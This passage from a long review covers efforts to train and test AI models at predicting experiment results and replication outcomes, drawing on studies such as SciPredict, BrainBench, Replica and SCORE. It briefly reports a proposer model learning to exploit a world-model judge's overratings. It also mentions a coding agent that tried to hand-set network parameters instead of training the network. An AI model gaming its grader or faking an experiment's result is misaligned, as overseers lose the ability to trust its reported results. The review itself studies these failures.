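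The reward formula probably contributed. On this problem, the reward was 1 divided by the trained model's error. The unchanged program had an error of 3.255, so an idea that ran without doing harm earned about 0.307. The best idea from the evolutionary search had an error of 3.141, which gives a reward of 0.318, only 0.011 higher. The average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246, the same rise that would occur if the share of ideas that ran went from 63% to 80% and none of them improved on the original program. The model may have learned which ideas are easy to program and little about which ones are good.

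A better reward wouldn't fully solve the problem, because ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average result, while research depends mostly on the best one. Suppose a safe idea always brings a 1% improvement, while each risky idea has a one in fifty chance of bringing a 20% improvement and otherwise brings nothing. The risky ideas average 0.4%, so a model that has learned to maximise its average would suggest the safe idea every time. But a lab that tries 100 different risky ideas has an 87% chance of finding at least one 20% improvement and can throw the failures away, so a researcher with good taste would recommend trying them.

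Si and colleagues tried penalising ideas that resembled one another, rewarding longer reasoning and showing the model its earlier proposals. None of these clearly helped in the first rounds, so they ended those runs early. Their results show that a rising reward curve isn't evidence of improving taste, even when every label comes from a real experiment. Their search experiments used much stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.5, so the comparison doesn't show that search is better than reinforcement learning in general.

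### Predicted results as rewards

Reinforcement learning also needs far more labels than most labs can afford. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a training run has 100 updates, with 32 research situations per update and 8 proposals per situation. That run requires 25,600 results. At 45 GPU-hours each, they would take about 1.15 million GPU-hours and cost more than $16 million.

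One way to save money is to reward proposals using a research world model's predictions. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* for agents that write machine-learning programs, and ran only about 10% of the groups of programs. Training was three to four times faster than training on real results alone and worked at least as well.

Their analysis splits a prediction into the true score, a bias and random noise. They prove a limit on how far the trained agent can fall short of the best possible one. The part of this limit that comes from noise shrinks with smaller training steps, but the part that comes from bias stays the same however long training goes on. To reduce the bias, they use the programs they ran to fit a rising curve from predicted to real scores, then correct all the predictions with it. This fixes predictions that are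 consistently too high or too low. But a rising curve never reverses the order of two predictions, so it can't correct the ranking when the world model scores a bad program above a good one.

Lin and colleagues found that such mistakes get worse as training proceeds. They trained Qwen3.8-27B to propose improvements to small language models, with GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, as the world model. When GPT-6 Sol relied on the same 100 records throughout, it correctly ordered 72% of pairs of proposals early in training and only 37% at the end, which is worse than guessing. Reinforcement learning had steered Qwen3.8-27B towards proposals that GPT-6 Sol overrated. For example, GPT-6 Sol predicted that one change to NanoChat's optimizer would help, but the change did harm. The share of NanoChat proposals with this change rose from 30% to 79%.

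The remedy was to pause training a few times, run the proposals that GPT-6 Sol rated highest, and add the results to its records. After the first pause, the share of proposals with the harmful optimizer change fell to 8%. GPT-6 Sol still ordered 61% of pairs correctly at the end. Running the same number of random proposals instead led to a much weaker proposer. Running the highest-rated ones was meant to catch the errors that training was about to reinforce, though random checks are still better for estimating how often a model is wrong overall.

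The procedure used 200 real experiments in total. On tasks kept out of training, the trained model's proposals improved autoregressive models (the usual kind, which predict text in order) by an average of 0.017 bits per byte, compared with 0.006 for GPT-6 Sol with 300 records in its prompt. Before training, the same model's proposals made results worse on average. Lin and colleagues also gave extra reward to unusual kinds of proposal and ranked repeated ones last. Perhaps as a result, the best of every four proposals improved along with the average, with its gain rising from 0.011 to 0.023.

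But the advantage was uneven. The trained model beat GPT-6 Sol with records in only 52% of the 60 research situations, and about four fifths of its total gain came from the 12 situations that involved Qwen3 models. On NanoChat, its proposals made results slightly worse on average, and GPT-6 Sol with records did better in all 17 situations. The Qwen3 result doesn't seem to depend on training on Qwen3 experiments, because a version trained without them still gained 0.054 on Qwen3, against 0.022 for GPT-6 Sol. However, large gains may have been easier to find on Qwen3, since even the untrained model's best proposals gained about three times as much there as on OLMo-3.

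### Replica and Faraday

Published papers can also supply experiments for an agent to run. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) introduces *Replica*, a set of 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers. In each task, an agent gets a paper with one results figure blacked out, and has an hour and a seventh of a GPU to redo the experiment and produce the figure. Unlike an agent that forecasts whether other people's replications will succeed, this agent does the replication itself and is rewarded for how well it does it.

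Most of the original experiments are too large to run in an hour, so the agent must decide what it can shrink without losing the point. This is good practice in tactical taste but not in strategic taste, because the question comes from the paper. The papers are also well known, so the agent rarely practises recognising an idea that doesn't work.

No program can check whether a smaller experiment is faithful to the original, so another AI model grades it. For each task, Claude Opus 4.7 writes a scoring guide without seeing the hidden figure. A grader based on GPT-5.5 then compares the agent's code and figure with the original and scores five things, including whether the experiment tests the paper's claim and whether the agent cheated. It also estimates how much each of the agent's steps contributed, which helps when one late result has to serve as feedback on many decisions.

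Falck and colleagues used these grades to train *Faraday*, an agent with 27 billion parameters that delegates programming to the much larger GPT-5.5. It scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks it had trained on, and on 60% of new tasks from AI for science. Having another model rewrite GPT-5.5's instructions over 24 rounds of attempts hardly helped, though Faraday trained for more than 400 rounds of the same size. In one task, the coding agent tried to set a network's parameters by hand because training wasn't working. Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network, as the paper's claim required.

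The grader is the weak point. Falck and colleagues paid researchers who had a PhD or were working towards one to rank attempts at the same task. The grader and the researchers agreed on about 60% of pairs, while two researchers agreed on about 65% (converted from rank correlations of 0.19 and 0.30). The tasks were unusually contentious, because they were chosen from those on which the grader disagreed with a simpler one. Still, Faraday was trained to score well with this grader, and the 73% and 60% come from the same grader. In a second study, people preferred Faraday's attempt to both rivals' in 29 of 41 cases, about twice as often as chance. But the grader had already given Faraday a clear lead in all of these cases, so nobody yet knows whether people would prefer its work on average.

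### Prediction cards

An agent that runs its own experiments can also revise its expectations after seeing the results. If it predicts a large improvement and gets a small one, it may record a success and move on to the next small adjustment. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes how an earlier system from the same team drifted towards such adjustments while studying how a simulated four-legged robot navigates between obstacles.

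Their new system fills in a card for each experiment. Before training starts, it records the reason for running the experiment, the predicted result and which result would prove the prediction wrong. This part is then locked, and the actual result and an analysis are added to the same card later. In one case the robot's score improved by 2.6 points, but the prediction on the card required at least 3, so the system recorded it as false.

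Zhang and colleagues ran the system twice, once with an added component called kkanbu, which stores one researcher's preferences about research and answers questions on their behalf. The component decided which experiments to propose and what to look for in the results. Of 27 predictions in each run, 20 were false with kkanbu and 19 without it. The best robot trained without kkanbu scored 91 out of 100, compared with 88 for the best one trained with it.

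That run reached its result by tracing two failures to the expert program that the robot was imitating, which never stepped sideways in 8.65 million recorded moments. The system added sidestepping and braking to the expert and trained the robot again. However, it had found the same flaw independently in seven parallel lines of research before acting on it in one of them. The run with kkanbu passed lessons between lines of research more quickly and tried a wider range of approaches, including a filter that corrected a trained robot's movements and raised its score from 87.5 to 92.4. Different people operated the two runs, which may explain some of these differences.

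Both runs used cards, so comparing them can't show that cards prevent drift. The only evidence that they do is that the earlier system drifted and the new one didn't, and much else changed between the two systems.

The cards would also make good training data. Each one pairs a prediction with its result and records why the system expected something else, and failures are kept. Zhang and colleagues haven't trained a model on theirs, and 54 finished experiments would be too few to teach it much. The cards also give a threshold but not how likely the system thought it was to be reached. If three quarters of a system's bold predictions fail, its cards would look the same whether it expected that failure rate or expected every prediction to succeed. Adding a probability to each card would distinguish a well-calibrated system from an overconfident one.

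## Predicting experiments in natural and social science

Experiments on mice or catalysts can take months, and a survey experiment may need more than a thousand participants. Accurate predictions would therefore save more in these fields than in machine learning. But results to test predictions against also take longer to produce, so most tests use results from other people's studies. Language models have done badly on some of these tests and better than experts on others, largely because the tests differ in what the models had to predict and how researchers scored the predictions.

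### 405 experiments from recent papers

Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *SciPredict*, tested 15 models on 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. All the questions come from papers that first appeared after March 31, 2025, and the models couldn't search the web. For each one, a specialist described the experiment without giving away the result. In one case, the models had to predict what happens to a beam of cold rubidium atoms when physicists increase the power of the trap that cools them. (More atoms come out, but their temperature hardly changes.)

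About 40% of the questions are multiple choice, with three or four options. Another 28% ask for a number, which is correct if it falls within a range an expert set to allow for measurement error. The rest ask for a written answer. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, grades each written answer pass or fail against an expert's list of up to ten statements. Gemini 3 Pro also had the highest score of the 15 models, but using GPT-5.2 as the grader instead made no significant difference.

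Written answers can be very hard to get right. For a question about dopamine and fear in mice, the expert listed seven statements that the answer should contain. If a pass requires all seven, a model with an 80% chance of getting each one right would pass only 21% of the time, assuming its mistakes are unrelated.

The models scored between 14% and 26%, and a separate group of experts scored about 20%. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions and failing all the others would give a score of 10–13%, so the weakest models did hardly better.

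It is less clear whether the best model beat the experts. Gemini 3 Pro answered 25% of the questions correctly, and most of its lead came from chemistry, where it scored 26% and the experts 9%. It was about one percentage point ahead in biology and level with them in physics. Sehwag and colleagues tried to match the experts to questions in their own research areas, but their list of respondents' specialities includes zoology under quantum and atomic physics, and digital technologies for education under polymer chemistry. Experts who specialised in the fields they were asked about might have done better.

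### Knowing which results are predictable

Sehwag and colleagues also asked the experts and models to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. The experts were right on about 5% of the questions they rated least feasible and about 80% of those they rated most feasible. The models were right on about 20% whatever rating they gave. The models' confidence ratings were no more useful. Gemini 3 Pro's average confidence was 4.4 out of 5, although it got three quarters of the questions wrong.

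This matters for research taste because choosing an experiment partly means judging whether you already know how it will turn out. Suppose a lab has 100 proposed experiments, and its experts can predict 20 of them with 80% accuracy and the other 80 with 5% accuracy, which averages 20%. If the lab accepts the experts' predictions for the first 20 and runs only the other 80, it gets 16 of the 20 right. A model that is 20% accurate on every experiment has the same average accuracy, but if the lab used the model's predictions to skip 20 experiments, it would get only 4 of them right.

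A lab also learns more from a result it can't predict. By the entropy formula used earlier for noisy labels, an experiment with two equally likely results yields 1 bit of information, while one whose result the lab is already 95% sure of yields only 0.29 bits. A researcher also has to judge whether the result would change what anyone does next, because some unpredictable results, such as the exact number of dust particles on a lab bench, aren't worth finding out. SciPredict doesn't test this judgment.

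The 80% figure calls for some caution. The experts were right on only about 20% of the questions overall, so at most about a fifth of their answers were in the top category. Some of their success may also come from finding earlier results. For example, an expert called a question about particle collisions "very feasible" because an earlier experiment had measured almost the same quantity at about 0.4. The expert answered 0.4, the top of the accepted range of 0.25 to 0.40. This answer cites specific figures in earlier papers, so the experts could probably look things up, whereas the models couldn't. Checking whether somebody has already done an experiment is a legitimate part of taste, but a model with a search engine might do it too.

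The models did better on questions that experts had rated as more feasible, so a lab could use an expert's ratings to decide when to trust a model's predictions. A developer might also be able to train a model to judge when its own predictions can be trusted, since rewarding a good Brier score has improved calibration on world events. Sehwag and colleagues tested the models without this training.

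The models were also bad at identifying which facts were relevant. When experts supplied background facts, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points on average, even though every model had already learned more than 70% of those facts. When the models wrote their own background, most were less accurate than with no background at all. However, the experts had already read the paper's results when they chose the facts, so their choice may have hinted at the answer.

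### Real and altered abstracts

Language models looked much better on BrainBench, an earlier test from neuroscience. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes*, a team from University College London and other institutions took the abstracts of real studies, and neuroscientists wrote a second version of each with the same background and methods but plausible, wrong results. Models and human experts then had to pick the real abstract. Fifteen models were right 81% of the time on average, compared with 63% for 171 neuroscientists and 66% for those with the most expertise. Further training on neuroscience papers raised one model's accuracy from 83% to 86%.

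The team measured how likely each abstract was under each model and counted the more likely one as that model's choice, so the models didn't have to state a prediction.

This differs from forecasting a new study because scientists write an abstract after they know the result. They probably emphasise the background that leads up to it, so a false result may fit the rest of the text less well, even to a reader who couldn't have predicted the real one. The person who altered the abstract may also have a slightly different writing style. Somebody planning a study has neither clue and isn't given just two possible results to choose between. Bradley Love, the senior researcher on the team, saw the high scores as a sign that a great deal of science "is not truly novel", but some of the success may come from the test's format.

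In BrainBench, but not in SciPredict, models were more often right when they were more confident. This may be because BrainBench measured confidence by the difference in a model's perplexity on the two abstracts, while SciPredict asked models to rate their own confidence. Perplexity may therefore carry information about a model's reliability that its self-ratings don't. But the tests differ in many other ways, so this is only a guess.

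### Survey experiments

Language models have been most successful at predicting how people respond to surveys. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues) collected 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans. In a typical experiment of this kind, researchers show different messages to randomly assigned groups and compare the groups' answers to a question.

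GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, received a description of a hypothetical American, one of the messages and the survey question, and predicted how that person would answer. The researchers averaged the predicted answers for each message and used the difference between the averages as the forecast of the effect.

This working paper reports a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects. If both roughly follow a bell curve, a model with that correlation would pick the larger of two effects about 82% of the time. A later version, *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments* (*Nature*, 2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. It again reports a strong correlation, with accuracy similar to that of pooled human forecasts.

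GPT-4 might have read about some of these studies, so the researchers looked separately at those that hadn't been published or posted online by the model's cutoff date. The correlation for these studies was 0.90 in the working paper and remained high in the *Nature* version, so memory of the results can't explain GPT-4's success. A correlation also tends to rise when the true effects are more spread out, so the higher figure doesn't mean that GPT-4 predicts unpublished studies better.

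GPT-4 was much worse at predicting how large the effects would be. Its predictions were on average about twice the real size, according to Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. The correlation doesn't reveal this, since a model that exactly doubled every effect would still have a perfect correlation. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many participants, so a team that relied on GPT-4's estimate would recruit only about a quarter of the people it needed. If the exaggeration is consistent, the team can correct for it by halving the predictions.

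The *Nature* version also covers 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many ways of achieving the same goal, such as getting more people vaccinated. The correlations were lower for the megastudies, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Megastudies are closer to the choices researchers face, since a team usually compares several ideas for solving one problem. Across the 70 separate experiments, GPT-4 could do well partly by knowing that some topics produce larger effects than others, which doesn't help a team choose between two messages on the same topic. Bickley notes that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. The people and the model must therefore have made somewhat different mistakes.

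GPT-4 also matched experts on a single large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) reports that the correlation between forecasts and results was 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for 119 experts. In a second experiment, people recruited through a university made more accurate forecasts when they could consult a GPT-4 chatbot.

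People's behaviour can differ from their survey answers. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) therefore tested language models on 276 field experiments, which measure behaviour in real settings. Accuracy was 78%, but lower for experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

More specific predictions are harder. *The AI interviewer* describes a study in which Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. Predicting individuals is harder than predicting averages, where errors about different people can cancel out. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) discusses a study of digital twins, which are AI models of particular people, and reports that they don't yet reproduce those people's views.

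Training on past experiments improves predictions of human behaviour. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) used participants' responses from 210 studies. After fine-tuning, a model's predictions were 26% closer to the real responses in studies it hadn't seen, and 71% closer for new conditions in studies where it had trained on some of the others. Records from the same setting also helped most when models predicted machine-learning experiments.

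### Why the scores differ so much

| Test | Task | Score from guessing | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainBench | Pick the real abstract out of two | 50% | 81% on average | 63% |
| SciPredict | Choose an option, write an answer or give a number | about 10–13% | 14–26% | about 20% |
| 70 survey experiments | Predict effects (scored by correlation) | 0 | 0.85 | similar |
| Study of emotions and gender | Predict effects (scored by correlation) | 0 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

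Part of the gap between BrainBench and SciPredict comes from lucky guesses. If a model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, it needs to know only 62% of the answers to score 81% on pairs. By the same calculation, the neuroscientists knew 26%, which is much closer to the 20% that experts scored on SciPredict. Studies of machine-learning ideas also use pairs, so lucky guesses raise their scores of around 77% too.

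Answer options make a lucky guess possible, and they also reveal something about the result. In a SciPredict question about compressed copper, three of the four options describe the shock waves as highly planar, so a test-taker can infer that they probably were. When Sehwag and colleagues removed the options from their multiple-choice questions and had models write answers about the same experiments, accuracy fell for nearly every model family. A researcher with a new idea has no list of options, so the lower scores are a better guide to how useful a model would be.

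Scores also depend on whether the model has to rank results or predict exact values. A model that ranks every experiment correctly but predicts values twice as large as the real ones could have a correlation of 1 with the real values, but it would fail nearly all of SciPredict's numerical questions. For example, the accepted range is 7.2 to 8.8 decibels for a question about how far a light modulator drifts from its setting. Such a range is too strict for a lab that only has to decide which experiment to run first, since the right order may be enough.

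The remaining difference may be how much people have already written about the subject. They have written a great deal about how Americans react to arguments on taxes or vaccines, so a model may work out much of the answer before anyone runs the survey. They have written much less about the effect of a particular peptide gel on rat tendons, the subject of another SciPredict question. Even within economics, *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026) found that models contain considerable predictive information about some variables and much less about others. Success with surveys is therefore weak evidence that a model could predict results in a new field.

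### Newer models

These scores probably understate what current models can do. In the study by Lippert and colleagues, GPT-3.5 showed almost no skill, with a correlation of only 0.07, but the next generation of the model performed at an expert level. Claude Opus 5.5's recent success at predicting the effects of changes to machine-learning programs also suggests that current models would do better.

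Nobody seems to have published SciPredict scores for the latest models. The *SciPredict* leaderboard from Scale Labs, the research arm of the company that built the test, lists no model released after December 2025. In October 2026, Scale Labs' main leaderboard page had results for GPT-6 Astra on many other benchmarks but didn't include SciPredict.

*The Singularity Gate* tests some models released in between on findings that overturned accepted views and came out after the models' cutoff dates. Such findings should be especially hard to predict from existing text, because most of that text supports the older view. The wording of the questions doesn't hint at the answers. Claude Opus 4.7 leads in four of the six broad fields, and GPT-5.5 leads in physics and astronomy.

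Anyone who tests a current model on SciPredict will also have to rule out memory, since the model may have read the papers from 2025. New questions would be expensive, because Sehwag and colleagues spent $336,000 and 7,380 hours of experts' time on the original 405, or about $830 and 18 hours per question. The $830 is roughly four times the price of a label from a small machine-learning experiment, even though other scientists had already paid for the experiments behind the questions. At that price, 10,000 training labels would cost $8.3 million.

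## Predicting which findings replicate

Many published results don't hold up when somebody repeats the study, so a model that learns to predict published results will learn some false ones. A *replication* tests the same question on new data, which gives a later and usually better answer. A forecaster predicting whether a result will replicate has already seen the original result and has to judge how far to trust it. This judgment belongs to the part of tactical taste that deals with interpreting results, but it also matters when choosing projects, because a team that builds on a false finding may waste years.

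### What a replication label means

Most projects call a replication successful if it finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. A result is significant if one at least as strong would occur less than 5% of the time when there is no effect (a p-value below 0.05).

Suppose a study found a correlation of 0.25 between sleep and memory, and three teams try to replicate it.

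| Team | Participants | Correlation found | p-value | Significant in the same direction | Original 0.25 within the new margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 545 | 0.10 | 0.02 | yes | no |
| B | 545 | 0.08 | 0.06 | no | no |
| C | 50 | 0.25 | 0.08 | no | yes |

Teams A and B found almost the same result but get opposite labels. Team C found exactly the original correlation, but its replication counts as a failure because 50 people are too few to rule out chance. If success meant agreeing with the size of the original effect, only Team C would have succeeded.

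Whether a finding counts as replicated depends on the definition of success. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) applied 13 definitions to replications of 164 papers. The success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest figure comes from pooling the original data with the new data, which favours success because the original data had already shown an effect.

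A failed replication may have missed a real effect that is smaller than the original study reported. *Statistical power* is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size. The median replication had 99.6% power to detect an effect as large as the original one, but the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. With the median sample of 545 participants, a study has only about a 65% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10, so about a third of replications of a real effect that small would count as "failed".

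Some shrinkage in effect sizes is expected because the project replicated only positive results. If the true correlation is 0.10, an original study with 206 participants (again the median) has to find a correlation of at least 0.14 to reach significance, so every such study that reaches significance overestimates the effect.

A failed replication is weaker evidence than a successful one. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (Vu and Faridani, 2026) considers an economics experiment with a p-value of exactly 0.05 and estimates a 16% chance that its true effect is close to zero. A successful replication lowers this chance to 2%, while a failed one raises it only to 21%. Larger replications make failures more informative, but a model trained on replication outcomes may still learn to treat small real effects as false.

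People can also disagree about whether a study is a replication. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on which feature of Obama mattered, and the original theory may not specify which.

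Even a perfectly accurate replication label would capture only part of research taste. Two studies can share a flaw and so support the same wrong interpretation, and a finding can replicate every time without being worth knowing. A model rewarded only for picking replicable findings would learn to favour safe and obvious ones.

### SCORE and its human forecasters

Those 164 papers came from SCORE, a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, began funding in 2019 to find faster ways of judging research. It involved 865 researchers and sampled claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018, in fields from criminology to finance. The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes open research practices, coordinated the replications. Its *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) describes the results, which came out that April.

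By the usual definition, 49% of the papers replicated. For another 10%, the replication produced a significant result that contradicted the original pattern, and for the rest it showed no clear effect. Replication rates in the six broad disciplines ranged from 42.5% to 63.1%, but the differences could easily be due to chance, so a forecaster gains little from knowing the field.

Two teams collected human forecasts of replicability for about 3,000 papers. Replication Markets let people trade contracts that paid out if a study replicated, and used the final price as the predicted probability. In repliCATS, small groups discussed each claim, and the organisers combined the members' estimates mathematically. Mody and colleagues compare the two in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*.

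Replication Markets was typically right about 73% of the time and repliCATS 68%. Their best versions reached 76% and 78% respectively, though the Center's press release gives these two figures in the opposite order. The typical figures are a fairer guide, because picking the best version after seeing the answers overstates both methods' accuracy. Both teams had a typical AUC of 0.76. AUC is the chance that a claim that replicated had received a higher forecast than one that failed, so it is much like pairwise accuracy.

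Mody and colleagues could check these forecasts against only 37 replications, just over 1% of the papers, so the 95% margin of error on the 73% figure is about 14 percentage points. The New York Times (2026) reports that experts were right about three quarters of the time on 132 replications, which would be much stronger evidence.

People may do worse on new subjects. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science*, a study of claims from preprints about the COVID-19 pandemic, experienced participants had an average accuracy of only 0.57 after discussing the claims.

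### The three machine methods

SCORE also paid for three automated systems, all of which started by turning each paper into a set of features.

Synthetic Markets, a system from Pennsylvania State University, replaced human traders with simple programs. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh et al., 2026) describes a version trained on 402 earlier replications. The system represents each claim with 41 features, such as its statistical evidence, authors and journal. Each trading program represents one past replication and bets that similar claims will turn out the same way. It buys only when a new claim's features are close enough to those of its own study and the price is low enough. Training keeps the programs that make money and adds slightly altered copies of them.

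MACROSCORE, from the University of Southern California, links claims in a *knowledge graph*, a network of facts and the relations between them. Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2022) extract details from each paper for the graph, such as the sample and effect sizes, in *Assessing scientific research papers with knowledge graphs*. According to MACROSCORE's *Scoring Scientific Research*, the project planned to add data on citations and coauthorship, then estimate replicability with probabilistic models that people could inspect.

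The third system, A+, came from the company Two Six Technologies. *Toward A Robust Method for Understanding the Replicability of Research* (Gelman, Clark and colleagues, 2021) describes an early version that works directly from a PDF. One model sorts sentences into kinds such as methodology and results, and another finds details such as how many participants the researchers excluded. Fixed rules pick out 25 kinds of statistical test and value. The system also scores how readable, subjective and positive the writing is, arranges everything into a map of the paper's argument, and predicts whether the finding will replicate. About a third of the details found by the best extraction model were wrong, so errors can build up from one step to the next.

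None of the three systems in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) could consistently predict which claims would replicate. One likely reason is that there were so few replications to learn from. The researchers designed the systems to predict experts' judgments of replicability. The systems' scores roughly matched the spread of the human ratings but didn't separate good claims from bad ones. Copying imperfect experts also reduces accuracy. By the formula for noisy labels, a system that agrees 70% of the time with experts who are right 73% of the time would be right only 59% of the time, if its copying errors are unrelated to the experts' mistakes.

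Training on real replications didn't solve the problem either. Chakravorti and colleagues tested their trading programs on 30 new SCORE claims. The final prices fell between 0.61 and 0.76, so the market predicted that all 30 would replicate, and 17 did. Its Brier score works out to 0.25 (lower is better), about the same as forecasting 50% for every claim. Of the 402 training examples, 351 came from psychology and economics and only five from education, so for some fields the programs had almost nothing to compare a new claim with.

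Chakravorti and colleagues also ran the markets with human researchers trading alongside the programs. They conclude that these hybrid markets matched or beat the programs alone in most fields. Over all 30 claims, the hybrid markets' Brier score was better by less than 0.01, and they made 16 correct calls, compared with 17 for the programs alone.

Gelman and colleagues cite two earlier automated methods that correctly predicted the results of older replications about 70% of the time. One used statistics and details of the study, and the other used the paper's wording. SCORE's results suggest that this accuracy doesn't carry over easily to a wider range of fields.

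### A public challenge in three rounds

In 2025 the Center for Open Science invited outside teams to predict which findings would replicate, using language models or any other automated method. In the first round, described in the Center's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025), teams got hundreds of past replication results for training. For each new claim, they received the text of the finding, information about the article and, where available, the effect size and p-value. They gave a probability that the claim would replicate.

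| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Source of the replications | SCORE | SCORE | Replicability Project: Health Behavior |
| Share that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams with a Brier score better than 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Gap in replication rate between the top and bottom fifths of forecasts | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

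The table shows each team's best entry. In the first round, every team would have done better by answering 50% each time, though they all beat a baseline of random probabilities.

To see what went wrong, one can split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

Uncertainty is r(1 − r), where r is the share of claims that replicate, so it is highest when r is one half. The other two parts require grouping claims with similar forecasts. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's replication rate and r, and measures how well the forecasts separate claims that replicate from those that don't. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's forecast and its replication rate.

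Suppose half of 100 claims replicate. A team gives 50 of them a 70% chance of replicating, and 60% do. It gives the other 50 a 30% chance, and 40% do. Uncertainty is 0.25, resolution is 0.1² = 0.01 and calibration error is also 0.01, so the score is 0.25. The team can tell better claims from worse ones, but its overconfidence cancels the benefit.

Besides being overconfident, the first-round forecasts barely separated claims that would replicate from those that wouldn't. The claims that teams rated highest replicated only four percentage points more often than those they rated lowest. In the second round, about 78% of the top fifth replicated, compared with 33% of the bottom fifth, and the Center for Open Science found that calibration had also improved. Teams could now train on the 132 first-round results, which came from the same programme as the new claims. That probably helped, but seven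 of the 15 teams were new, so better methods may have helped too.

### Why scores fell in the third round

The third round took its claims from a different source, and fewer of them replicated. Uncertainty was nearly the same in all three rounds (0.249, 0.247 and 0.249), so the task wasn't harder in that sense. But the teams had trained on results with a replication rate above 50%. A team that expected 55% of the claims to replicate when 46% did, and was otherwise well calibrated, would lose 0.09², or about 0.008.

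Resolution fell by a similar amount, from about 0.020 in the second round to 0.010 in the third, assuming the middle three fifths of the claims replicated at the average rate. Together, the two changes would move a well-calibrated team's score from about 0.23 to about 0.25, which is consistent with roughly half the teams ending up on each side of the line. The Center for Open Science suspects that calibration mattered more than resolution, because the claims with the highest forecasts replicated much less often than predicted.

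Luck also matters more with 41 claims. A team that always forecasts 30% or 70% and has a long-run score of 0.22 would score worse than 0.25 about one time in seven on 41 claims, but only about one time in forty on 130. The third round therefore can't show whether the teams' methods work less well for health research. Testing the methods on new SCORE claims and new health claims in the same round would be a better way to find out.

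The Center planned to publish a fuller analysis in autumn 2026 but doesn't seem to have done so by early December. It had earlier said that automated forecasts would need to score below 0.20 consistently to be a practical way to evaluate research. A perfectly calibrated team could reach about 0.20 by splitting the claims into halves with replication rates of about 72% and 28%.

### Markets and p-values

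Human prediction markets haven't reached that target either. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, ran markets on well-known findings about social behaviour and decision making that students at the University of Hong Kong were replicating. Between 37 and 56 people traded on each finding. Market prices correctly predicted 18 of the 28 outcomes, compared with 16 for always predicting success, and had a Brier score of 0.22. The correlation between prices and outcomes was 0.43, compared with 0.58 in pooled data from earlier markets.

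The traders were too optimistic. Their prices implied that 70% of the findings would replicate, but only 57% did. Earlier markets had overestimated the replication rate by 14 percentage points, and subtracting 14 points from every price would have improved the score to about 0.20. So past replications can help correct a forecaster's general optimism, even when there are too few of them for the forecaster to learn which findings to trust.

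Vu and Faridani predict replication from the original p-value alone, which is much cheaper than running a prediction market. On earlier replication projects, their forecasts had a lower average squared error than those of prediction markets.

The model assumes that each original study measures a true effect plus random error, and that a replication of the same size measures the same effect with fresh error. If an original result only just reached significance and its estimate was exactly right, the replication would have a 50% chance of being significant. But most estimates that only just reach significance are too high, so the chance is lower, between 10% and 25% depending on the field. In experimental economics, the chance of a significant replication rises to 40% when the original p-value is 0.01, and reaches 80% only when it is below 0.00006.

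Vu and Faridani work out these chances by estimating how large true effects tend to be in each field. Journals' preference for significant results doesn't affect the chance that a finding with a given p-value replicates, as long as journals treat all findings with that p-value alike.

The p-value is therefore the baseline to beat for any AI system for judging research. No team beat 0.25 in the first round of the challenge, which is puzzling because most claims came with a p-value. Perhaps p-values are less informative across SCORE's mix of experiments, surveys and government statistics than in the laboratory studies that earlier projects replicated.

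### Language models as participants

Another approach is to have a language model play the participants. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (Saynova, Hansson and colleagues, 2025) did this for 14 studies that a large project had already repeated with people, nine of them successfully. The researchers generated 1,000 sets of answers per study and checked whether the original effect appeared.

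The paper scores models by F1, which combines the share of predicted replications that were correct with the share of actual replications that the model predicted. The best score it highlights is 77%, from the small open-weight model Mistral 7B. GPT-4o scored 67%. But predicting that every study will replicate gives an F1 of 78%, so these scores aren't evidence of skill. More encouragingly, when a model reproduced an effect, people usually had too. However, this finding is based on about a dozen studies per model, and the results came out in 2018, so they may have been in the models' training data.

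The simulated participants also answered too much alike. When Saynova and colleagues set the models to give less random answers, some effects came out more than ten times as large as any in the human studies, because effect size is measured relative to how much answers vary. These models are now old, and newer ones might do much better.

### How many labels a year

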